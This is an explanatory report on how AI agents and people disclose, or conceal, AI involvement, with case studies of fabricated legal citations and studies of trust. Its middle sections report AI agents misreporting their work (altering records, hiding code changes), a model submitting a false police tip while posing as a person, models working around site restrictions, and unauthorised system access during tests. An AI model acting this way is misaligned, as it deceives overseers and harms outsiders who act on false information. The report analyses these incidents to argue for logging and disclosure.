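Some agents have hidden what they are. According to Pattison and colleagues, early agents such as PerplexityBot ignored websites' stated preferences about automated visitors and obscured the technical signs that would have let sites block them. Newer tools such as OpenClaw can control a browser where the user is already logged in, so their activity may look like an ordinary customer's.

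Developers have a reason to hide their agents, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service. A US court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging under which an agent needs permission from the website as well as from its user. Under that standard, a website could still block an agent that proved its user had authorised it.

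They propose that agents identify themselves and that websites, in return, publish their rules on agents and restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. Websites have legitimate concerns. Some told the researchers that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would, and a support group may want only human members. But if websites can block any agent that identifies itself, a disclosure rule will mostly penalise the developers who obey it.

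Organisations often can't tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If five agents share a key and one emails a supplier, the organisation's records show that one of the five sent the email, but not which one.

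Better technical identification would still leave legal questions open. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority was entitled to do so. The supplier's sales manager might receive a valid credential from an agent that a junior employee had no right to send.

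### How a chain of agents loses information

In paragraph 31, the European Commission also expects agents to disclose themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation, reporting and validation, including when an agent relies on another AI system's output. It is more useful to read this as requiring the agent to tell the lawyer that another AI produced part of the work, because read literally it only requires the agent to repeat that it is AI, which the lawyer already knows. Even under the more useful reading, the agent would not have to report which AI it was, what data it received or whether it finished.

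These details can be lost quickly. Suppose the lawyer tells a lead agent to review the supply agreement and keep the prices inside the firm. The lead agent asks a clause agent, also on the firm's system, to check the termination terms against case law. The clause agent sends the termination section, including the price of leaving early, to a research agent run by another company and asks it to look up six cases. The research agent can open only five of them.

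| Agent | Information it has | What it reports | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research agent | The termination section and five of the six cases | "Five cases support the clause. The sixth would not open." | Nothing important |
| Clause agent | The research agent's report, and a record of sending the section to another company | "The case law supports the clause." | The unread case and the other company |
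| Lead agent | The clause agent's one-sentence report | "Termination terms: low risk." | That the rating rests on another agent's research |

The lawyer reads "low risk" and moves on. No agent has invented anything, but the lawyer doesn't know that a case is still unread or that a confidential price has left the firm. The unread case could be one in which a court refused to enforce such a clause. The lead agent could not have warned the lawyer about that case even if asked, because the clause agent never told it the case was unread.

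Instructions can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. The lawyer told the lead agent to keep the prices inside the firm, but the lead agent's request to the clause agent mentioned only case law, so the clause agent never received the rule about prices and broke it.

A technical limit is more reliable than a repeated instruction. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each handover should narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it. If the lead agent isn't permitted to send prices outside the firm, no agent below it can be either. OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to accounts, handles one handover well, but there is no deployed standard for verifying permissions across several handovers. The law firm can enforce the limit on its own computers but has to trust the research company to do the same.

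Longer chains make omissions more likely. Suppose each agent that receives a warning has a 90% chance of including it in its report. The warning about the unread case has to appear in three successive reports to reach the lawyer, so its chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With five reports it would be 59%. The 90% is invented, and agents might pass on a serious warning more often than a minor one, but omissions add up to a substantial loss even when each summary is careful.

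### When agents misreport their work

Agents can also misreport what they did. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a change to computer code or mislabelled a transcript. In some cases the model was pursuing its own aim against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. These cases show what an agent might do, which helps developers design tests, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

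Monitoring of real use suggests that blatant dishonesty is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its Mythos Preview model, puts clearly dishonest behaviour at below 0.0002% of completions (single outputs from the model). Subagents gained extra permissions at a rate below 0.01%.

An agent may produce many completions in one job, so a low rate per completion can mean a much higher rate per job. If subagents gained extra permissions in one completion in 10,000, independently each time, this would happen in nearly one in ten jobs of 1,000 completions. The true rate could be much lower, since 0.01% is only an upper limit, or higher if the monitoring missed some cases. The figure for dishonesty covers only clear cases, so it would probably not include the clause agent's report that "the case law supports the clause", although that sentence would mislead the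 lawyer.

### What a log has to record

The lawyer can avoid depending on three summaries if the software running the agents keeps a log. Arbel and colleagues give a fictional example, set in 2030, of what can go wrong without a reliable log. Someone lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. One agent authorised the connection, but nobody can establish whose agent it was, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

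Every action in a chain should be traceable to a human principal, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. For each handover, a log that made this possible would need to record:

- which agent passed on the work, which agent received it, and the model and company behind each
- the instructions and limits that came with the task
- which files the receiving agent could open and which it did open
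- every message, purchase or other action outside the system, with the time
- whether each step finished, failed or stopped partway
- the full report that came back, before another agent summarised it

The log has to outlast the subagents, which may run for only a few minutes. The software that runs the agents should write it, since its records are more reliable than an agent's own account. A log that copies the contents of every file creates its own confidentiality problem, but the firm can record that an agent opened page 31 without storing what was on it.

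The lawyer won't read thousands of log entries to check one memo. The software can copy every failed or unfinished step to the top of the memo word for word, without letting an agent summarise it. "One of six cases would not open" would then reach the lawyer no matter how many agents passed the work along. The log would also show that the termination section had gone to another company, if the firm's own system sent it. The firm would need a contract with the research company to see what happened after that.

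### When a subagent matters to the principal

Most subagents are not worth mentioning. If the lead agent gave each of the forty pages to a copy of itself, on the same computers and with the same limits, the lawyer would have little use for forty notices. A reasonable principal would probably want to know about a subagent if:

- it gets access to data the principal did not expect it to see
- a different company runs it
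- it can act outside the system, for example by sending messages, spending money or deleting files
- it makes a judgment that the principal had reserved for a person
- its work fails or remains unfinished, but the agent above it reports the work as done

The research agent in the example belongs to another company and received a confidential price, so the lawyer should have been told about it before the clause agent sent anything. These two triggers for disclosure, outside ownership and confidential information, follow from the older rules on outsourcing. An agent's power to act matters because some mistakes are hard to undo. The lawyer can correct a bad summary before the client relies on it, but can't recall an email that the supplier has already read.

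People can more easily miss that an agent has made a judgment they reserved for themselves. A lawyer might tell the lead agent to list the risks but let the lawyer decide which ones the client should accept. If a subagent then rates a clause "low risk" and the lawyer reads only the clauses rated "high", the subagent has made part of that decision. The lawyer may not realise this unless the memo shows which agent assigned the ratings and on what basis.

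A switch to a cheaper model from the same company is a borderline case. The data stays with that company, and the lawyer may not care which model read a page. But if the firm tested only the stronger model before relying on it, those tests no longer show how many errors to expect, and the lawyer should know about the switch.

Principals need to hear about failed work when they receive the report, and about the other triggers before the handover, while they can still refuse it. But asking each time could become unworkable. A lawyer who received fifty requests during one contract review would probably start approving them without reading them. Otsuka and colleagues criticise one proposed standard because it depends on human consent, which cannot keep pace with autonomous agents.

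The lawyer can avoid most of these requests by setting the terms beforehand. The lead agent might be allowed to use any number of subagents on the firm's own system, but have to ask before involving another company or contacting anyone. In the example, the lawyer would then only have to decide whether to send the termination section to the research company, and could remove the price first.

### Telling people after an agent has acted

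Sometimes an agent contacts someone by mistake, and disclosure is only possible afterwards. On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model as posing as a person.

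The police found out from Anthropic on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip. They searched the website's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Two days later, Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents, including one in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. Fortune reports that the company attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. Anthropic notified every government agency involved and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

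A notice on the form, at the start of the tip, that an AI agent wrote it during a test by Anthropic would have prevented most of the problem, because anyone who read it could have ignored the tip. The EU's rules do not apply to a Philadelphia website, but they would probably have required a notice in a similar European case. The European Commission counts AI content that prompts a human response as a possible interaction, and the AI Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

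The tip did no known harm, but even a small chance of harm justified warning the police quickly. A false tip that reached an investigator could waste weeks or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic could not have known from its own records whether a detective had followed up the tip. Only the police could check, and they had no reason to until someone told them it was false.

A company needs time to find an incident and confirm what happened. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip, and slow detection is a failure of monitoring, not of disclosure. But once a company has confirmed that its agent sent false information, it has little reason to delay disclosure until it understands the cause or has finished a public report. The police needed only the date, the page and the text of the tip to find it and disregard it.

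People affected by an AI agent's actions may be unable to find out about them on their own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Such an intrusion may leave no obvious sign, so the system's owner might learn of it only if the company running the test tells them.

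An agent's operator should promptly tell outsiders if the agent gave them false information they might act on, entered their systems without permission, or took or changed their data. The operator would not usually need to report that an agent opened a public page or abandoned a half-completed form, since the website's owner would have nothing to correct.

This depends on knowing whom the agent affected. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's most basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Anthropic was running its own test and could search its records. If a customer's agent had sent the tip through a subagent, the customer might not have known, and could have warned the police only if the agent's log recorded the submission and someone read it.

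## Cases in which hidden AI use did harm

The false tip to the Philadelphia police did no known harm, but other people have lost money, their lawyers or trust in a therapist after someone used AI without telling them. Some of the damage came from errors that a check would have caught. In other cases the work was good, but someone had deceived the recipient. People have also lost the chance to refuse the use of AI, or to check its work before relying on it. Disclosure prevents the deception and, if made early enough, preserves the chance to refuse or check, but it corrects an error only if it leads someone to look for one.

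### Errors that a check would have caught

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, was the first high-profile case of a lawyer citing AI-invented law in a brief, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a passenger's injury used ChatGPT to find precedents, and at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the lawyers at first stood by the citations. They also submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had written too. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as an author of the opinions.

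If the passenger's lawyers had disclosed in the brief that they used ChatGPT, the court would have had a reason to look up the cases sooner. But Avianca's lawyers challenged the citations without a disclosure, and the passenger's brief would still have had no real legal authority behind it. The passenger's lawyers could have prevented the problem by looking up the cases themselves.

These errors also harm opponents. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who warned that they waste the other party's time and money as well as the court's. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who cite invented cases sometimes win anyway, because they were right on the merits. The losing opponent has then also spent time and money searching for cases that don't exist.

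In Tom Withers's lawsuit against the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees, lawyers on both sides used AI without disclosing it. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI to prepare filings and a local lawyer who signed them without checking them. The filings cited six cases that did not exist, four for the city and two for Withers. The judge, Sharion Aycock, raised the problem after failing to find the cases, and later cancelled the trial. In June 2026, the *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi removed all four lawyers and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each. The clients got 60 days to find replacements. If Withers neither found one nor chose to represent himself, the court would dismiss his case. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers from Case* (2026) reports that the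 judge accused neither client of wrongdoing.

The local lawyers did not know that their co-counsel were using AI. Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, discussed the drafts with her co-counsel, Kathleen Wilson, and worked at a firm with an AI policy. She might have looked up the cited cases if Wilson had told her about the AI use. The city's local lawyer, Mark McClinton, had allowed his co-counsel, Kathryn Williams, to sign for him on filings he hadn't read, so he would not have seen a notice of AI use in them.

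Knowing the risk did not make the drafters check either. Williams's firm required its lawyers to verify the output of its AI tool, but she didn't. Two months after apologising to Judge Aycock, and after a judge had questioned her about AI in open court, Wilson filed two documents in a bankruptcy case that cited more invented law.

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing AI-written articles on personal finance under the byline "CNET Money Staff". It disclosed the automation only in a note that readers had to open the byline to see, where it also assured them that an editor had thoroughly checked the facts. One article incorrectly gave the first-year earnings on $10,000 saved at 3% interest as $10,300 instead of $300. After the news site Futurism drew attention to the articles in January 2023, CNET reviewed all 77 and corrected 41.

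A more prominent label would have made it clear who wrote the articles, but the assurance about fact-checking would still have misled readers. Someone who needs compound interest explained is also unlikely to spot a mistake in the explanation.

In 2026, a website called News-USA Today, which has no connection with the newspaper *USA Today*, quoted five invented experts within two months and said they worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF's Josh Richman described the fake quotes on Techdirt that June. They appeared in articles on subjects including police cameras and a family's search for a son missing in Japan. Richman plausibly infers that AI produced the names, and the fabrication itself is not in doubt because EFF knows who works there. An AI label might have made readers more sceptical, but EFF would still have appeared to hold opinions it had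 never expressed. An email to EFF before publication would have exposed the quotes.

### Lost chances to refuse or check

The person best placed to catch an error sometimes doesn't know that AI was used. Oscar Renee Sandoval is appealing his conviction for murdering the mother of his children, for which he received a life sentence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, Stephen Aarons, who became his lawyer at the appeal stage, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming it would produce "a bulletproof summary".

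The brief Aarons filed included testimony from four invented witnesses, two of them police officers, and attributed false testimony to real people about threats and the gunman's appearance. Aarons had checked neither the facts nor the law. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that he did not tell Sandoval about any of this, or that the court had begun proceedings over the brief. He had spoken only to Sandoval's family, and had mentioned "a problem with a brief" but not ChatGPT. In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Aarons $5,000, threw out every brief in the appeal and appointed a public defender to start again.

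Sandoval presumably sat through his own trial, so he could have told Aarons that these officers never testified. To do that, he would have needed to see the draft as well as know that ChatGPT had summarised the trial. With both, he might well have stopped the brief before Aarons filed it. Even if he had been told only about ChatGPT, he could have objected to the method or looked for another lawyer.

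In 2025, the Australian government published a review by Deloitte of a system that automatically penalises jobseekers on welfare. It had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the work. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which mentioned for the first time that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The government department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

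If Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI before delivering the report, the department could have asked who had checked the references, negotiated the price or refused to allow it. The department had the staff and bargaining power to do all of these. Deloitte disclosed its AI use in the corrected version, after Rudge had checked the references. Consultants have kept making such mistakes. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a report by another large firm as full of AI hallucinations (plausible but invented material).

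When work passes through several organisations, it matters which of them are told that AI was used. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which were invented titles attributed to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to compile the list and admitted that he had not checked it. He supplied it to King Features, which sells material to newspapers, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran it. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement.

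King Features prohibited its freelancers from using AI to create content. If Buscaglia had told the company that he had used AI, it would probably have rejected the list or had someone check it, and no reader would have seen an invented book. A label in the newspaper would have helped much less, because it would have left each reader to search for the titles when an editor could have done so once for everyone.

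Hidden AI use is also a problem in expert witnesses' reports, because these reports are evidence and opposing lawyers need to be able to question how the experts reached their opinions. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report. Early disclosure would let the opposing side ask which passages came from the AI, and would let the side that hired the expert have the work redone before a jury heard about it.

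In an earlier Minnesota case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, the state was defending its law on election deepfakes. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, used GPT-4o to help write a declaration for the state, and the declaration cited two articles that did not exist. In January 2025, the judge excluded it and refused to accept a corrected version, although Hancock stood by his opinions. The state therefore lost the evidence of a genuine expert. Its lawyers might have checked the references if they had known he used AI, though they could have checked them anyway.

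### Deception when the work was good

Koko, a non-profit service on which strangers send each other emotional support, let its volunteers use OpenAI's GPT-3 to draft replies. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support this way. Recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times had halved. But Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty". Koko withdrew the feature.

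Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that users had known about it. If he is right, Koko may not be a case of hidden use. But if some recipients did not understand what they had agreed to, the quality of the messages does not excuse that lack of understanding. For people who write to a peer-support service, part of the help is that another person cared enough to answer. Clear disclosure would have ended any deception, though apparently the messages would have been less comforting.

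In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published the stories of two therapy clients who had not known their therapists were using AI. One, Declan, was in an online session when his therapist accidentally shared a screen. He watched the therapist type what he was saying into ChatGPT and pick from its suggestions. Declan started echoing the suggestions, and the session went smoothly. When he raised it at their next session, the therapist cried and explained that they had run out of ideas for helping him, but still charged him for the session. The other client, Hope, had gone into therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people. She wrote to her therapist about the death of her dog and found the reply consoling until she noticed a line at the top, left over from the AI, offering a "more human, heartfelt version".

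Neither client complained of bad advice, and a check for errors would have found none. The therapists could have avoided deceiving them by disclosing the AI use, but Declan's therapist should have asked for his consent before he started talking. By the time Declan saw the screen, his words had gone to an outside company, and telling him afterward could not undo that. Hope's case is simpler, because a sentence admitting that the therapist had struggled to find the words and had used AI would have been honest, though she might have preferred a clumsier message written without AI.

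Disclosure cannot make every use acceptable. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* report about a police officer working on a grievous bodily harm case. The officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for "the most tear-jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep". A VPS, or victim personal statement, tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The Court of Appeal rejected the offender's attempt to challenge his four-year sentence, so the statement did not change the outcome, but the judges said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

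If the officer had disclosed the use of AI in the statement, a judge could have given it less weight. That would have protected the offender but not the mother. The court needed her own account, and the officer should have let her give it.

### Which cases come to light

Charlotin's database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 2,334 at the latest count, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The total is larger than the number of lawyers punished for using AI because it includes decisions that end in a warning and cases involving people representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, found in October that such people accounted for 885 of the database's 1,492 American entries, and lawyers for 587.

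Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better AI. But a case is normally counted only if a court finds, or at least implies, that someone relied on invented material. When AI misdescribes a real decision, the error is harder to notice than when it invents one, so errors may have fallen by less than the number of counted cases.

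*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented citations. Journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction of them, and most never became known as individual cases.

Even an audit like that finds only mistakes, so it misses papers whose authors used AI, said nothing and got everything right. Known cases are an even more biased sample, because people usually discover hidden AI use through an error. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose professionals hide their use of AI in 10,000 pieces of work, and 500 of these contain a serious error. If 40% of the faulty pieces and 1% of the sound ones come to light, the public will hear about 200 faulty pieces and 95 sound ones. About two-thirds of the known cases will then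 involve a serious error, although the true share is 5%.

In most of the cases above, invented witnesses, books or quotations revealed that AI had been used. Where the work was good, the AI use came to light by accident, as when Declan's therapist shared a screen, or because someone volunteered it, as when Koko's co-founder posted his results. Lists of known cases therefore leave out therapists who type the same questions into ChatGPT but never share their screens.

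The known cases show that hidden AI use can do serious harm, but not how often it does. They also can't show that it is usually harmless, because clients who never find out have no reason to complain. To measure how often it does harm, someone would have to sample work at random, find out where AI was involved, and check both the quality of the work and what the recipients believed. Russell and colleagues did the first part for newspapers, but their results do not show how many of the articles were wrong.

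### The cases compared

| Case | Work given to AI | Who did not know | Harm | Would disclosure alone have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Legal research | The court and Avianca | Invented precedents, wasted time | No, the lawyers had to look up the cases |
| Sandoval's appeal, 2026 | Summary of a murder trial | The client and the court | Invented witnesses, appeal briefs thrown out | Possibly, if the client had also read the draft |
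| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, 2026 | Research and drafting | The local lawyers and the court | Trial cancelled, both clients left without lawyers | Perhaps on Withers's side, probably not on the city's |
| Expert's report, 2026 | Help with the report | Possibly the court and the other side | The use of AI backfired at trial | Partly, by allowing early questions or a new report |
| *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2025 | Help with an expert's declaration | The court | Invented articles, evidence excluded | Only if it had led someone to check |
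| Police statement, 2026 | Victim personal statement | Apparently the sentencing court | A statement written to make the judge weep | No, the officer should not have used AI for it |
| Koko, 2023 | Drafts of supportive messages | Disputed | Possible deception of people in distress | Yes, if recipients had clearly understood it |
| Therapists, 2025 | Suggestions in a session, a message of condolence | The clients | Lost trust, private words sent to an outside company | Yes for the deception; using a client's words also needed consent |
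| Deloitte, 2025 | Parts of a government report | The department | Invented sources and quotation | Only if the department had demanded a check or refused |
| CNET, 2023 | Finance articles | Readers who did not open the byline | Wrong financial information | No, an editor had to correct the errors |
| *Chicago Sun-Times*, 2025 | Summer reading list | King Features, the newspapers and readers | Ten invented books | Probably, if the writer had told King Features |
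| News-USA Today, 2026 | Apparently whole articles | Readers | Invented experts speaking for EFF | No, the quotes would still have been false |

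## What disclosure does to trust and why people stay silent

Many of the professionals in these cases admitted using AI only after being caught. In experiments, people often trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, which suggests a practical reason for staying silent. This loss of trust does not explain all silence, because it varies with what the audience would otherwise have believed, and many people say nothing simply because nobody asked.

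### Thirteen experiments on trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use reduced trust in every one (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

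Trust still fell when the researchers softened the disclosure, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. It fell even among participants who knew AI well and used it often. It fell furthest when a third party exposed the use, for example with an AI detector. Disclosing therefore preserved more trust than being exposed, but less than staying silent and never being found out.

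Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, which is the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Their 2026 follow-up article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality, commitment and authenticity. In its example, a human resources manager tells colleagues that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may think that this is not how people normally hire, that she is avoiding effort, and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgment.

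People raised all three concerns in written interviews. In an experiment with invented scenarios and its replication, disclosure lowered the ratings for all three, and trust fell with them. The researchers varied only whether the person disclosed, so the results fit their explanation but don't prove that each concern causes the next. They deliberately left out competence, because using AI can make someone look either more capable or too dependent on a tool. On their account, a client could trust a designer less without expecting more mistakes.

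### When disclosure settles suspicion

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosure had a different effect in a study of research abstracts. The study took 150 machine learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make two more versions of each abstract, one by editing the original and the other by writing a new abstract from the paper. The 69 participants, who all had some training in statistics or computer science, rated their trust on a scale from −2 to 2. About half were told how each abstract had been written, while the rest had to guess.

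| Abstract | Mean trust when guessing | Mean trust when told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the researchers | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the researchers, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Trust was higher in the informed group for abstracts that people had written, including those AI had edited, but hardly differed for those AI had written alone. The comments help to explain this. Readers who had to guess looked for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing, while readers who knew the source wrote more about whether the abstract reported its results clearly. Those guessing correctly identified only 3 of 33 fully AI-written abstracts and suspected AI involvement in 18 of 32 that had none.

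The study is small, and it tested whether each average differed from zero, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the gap between the groups. Its results may well differ from Schilke and Reimann's because its uninformed readers were already wondering about AI, as the researchers had asked them to. A student who receives a grade may never have considered that software chose it, so disclosure introduces a doubt, whereas it can remove one for a reader who already suspects AI. The labels also came from the researchers, who had no reason to lie, and participants judged a text rather than a person who might have avoided effort.

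The amount of detail in a disclosure can also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) had people read political and lifestyle news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight with a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group's notices described what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

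The one-line notice made no clear difference to trust. Detailed notices lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but not in political ones. After the session without disclosures, half the readers were willing to subscribe to the outlet. After sessions with detailed notices, they were willing 28% of the time, although this drop was statistically clear only where AI had written most of the text. Yet when readers saw both kinds of notice, 22 of 34 preferred the detailed one. Eight of the 11 who preferred the one-line notice wanted a way to open further details.

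These results are tentative. The session without disclosures always came first, so boredom or practice could account for some of the change. Readers spent more tokens on checking an article's source in the later sessions, but they believed their tokens were limited and may have been saving them. An invitation to report errors might itself make readers expect errors. The researchers recruited 40 people and excluded six who missed or did not read a notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. More people would presumably miss such notices at home.

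Evidence from other settings is also mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports that studies of news found similar penalties, while an advertising study found effects in both directions. The research it reviews comes only from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. Schilke and Reimann, in an article for the University of Arizona, say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

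### How often people disclose

Measuring how often people leave AI use undisclosed requires knowing who used AI, and most studies can only estimate this. Russell and colleagues came closest for newspapers. They read 200 articles that the detector Pangram had flagged for AI use, and only 7 disclosed it. Pangram wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news according to its maker and 0.08% according to an outside study. When the researchers ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release, it flagged five, or 0.10%. Even at that rate, only about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms, or about two in a sample of 200. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but a competing detector agreed with Pangram on 88% of 1,000 articles. False alarms therefore cannot explain the lack of disclosure, although AI may have done only minor editing on some of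 the flagged articles.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found even fewer disclosures in scientific journals. About 70% of the 5,114 journals examined had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, the study found 76 that disclosed using AI in writing. The disclosure rate was rising and reached 0.43% in early 2025, when an estimated 40 or so papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

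That ratio does not mean that 39 authors broke a rule for every one who disclosed AI use. The method estimates AI use across large groups of papers, has no error rate for individual papers, and can misclassify formulaic prose or non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated. It also cannot distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI wrote, and some publishers do not require authors to disclose polishing.

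Disclosure is much more common where publishers or conferences ask for it. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosure statements in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. He and Bu's sample consisted mostly of open-access papers, which helps explain their lower figure. In computer science, Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, both of which had disclosure policies. But authors mostly disclosed polishing text and editing code, uses that researchers consider less in need of disclosure.

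The evidence on freelancers is self-reported. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 16 who told clients about their AI use only when asked, nine who disclosed it while stressing that they had stayed in control, eight who decided case by case, five who volunteered it, and three who would not disclose it at all.

| Work | Disclosed AI use | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US newspapers, 2025 | 7 (3.5%) | 200 articles that a detector had flagged |
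| Journal papers, 2023 to 2025 | 76 (0.1%) | 75,172 papers, with or without AI |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% | All articles in the sample from that year |
| ICLR 2026 | 64% | All submissions |
| Freelancers | 5 (12%) who volunteer it | 41 people interviewed |

The rows are not directly comparable. The newspaper figure is a share of articles that probably involved AI, while the journal and conference figures also include papers whose authors may have had nothing to disclose.

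Some authors stay silent for reasons other than fear of losing trust. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who had written partly with AI often misremembered, a week later, which ideas were theirs. Others feel guilty about using AI, or don't know what a statement should contain. The researchers built a form that drafts a disclosure statement from authors' answers about each stage of their work. In a trial with 31 authors, statements made with the form were more complete than those written without it, and the authors were no less comfortable with them.

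### Why silence can pay

When people do weigh the consequences, they may find silence more profitable. Suppose a freelance writer has used AI for a report. If the client suspects nothing, the writer will get another $1,000 of work from them over the next year. If the writer discloses the AI use, the client trusts them a little less and gives them $800. If the writer stays silent and the client finds out, the writer gets only $300. These amounts are invented, but their order matches what Schilke and Reimann found.

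Disclosing costs the writer $200 for certain. Staying silent costs $700, but only if the client finds out, so the better choice depends on how likely that is.

| Chance of being found out | Expected work if silent | Work if disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $965 | $800 |
| 20% | $860 | $800 |
| 50% | $650 | $800 |

Disclosing and staying silent earn a writer the same on average when the chance of being found out equals the cost of disclosing divided by the cost of exposure. Here that is 200 ÷ 700, or about 29%. When the chance is lower, a writer who discloses earns less on average than a silent one who used the same tool and did equally good work.

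A client can change this calculation. If the contract adds a $2,000 penalty for hidden use, exposure costs $2,700, and disclosure is cheaper on average once the chance of being found out exceeds about 7%. The client could achieve almost the same result without threatening anyone by making it clear that AI is welcome, which would reduce the cost of disclosure from $200 to $50. But if the chance of being found out is only 5% and disclosure still costs $200, exposure would have to cost more than $4,000 for disclosure to be cheaper.

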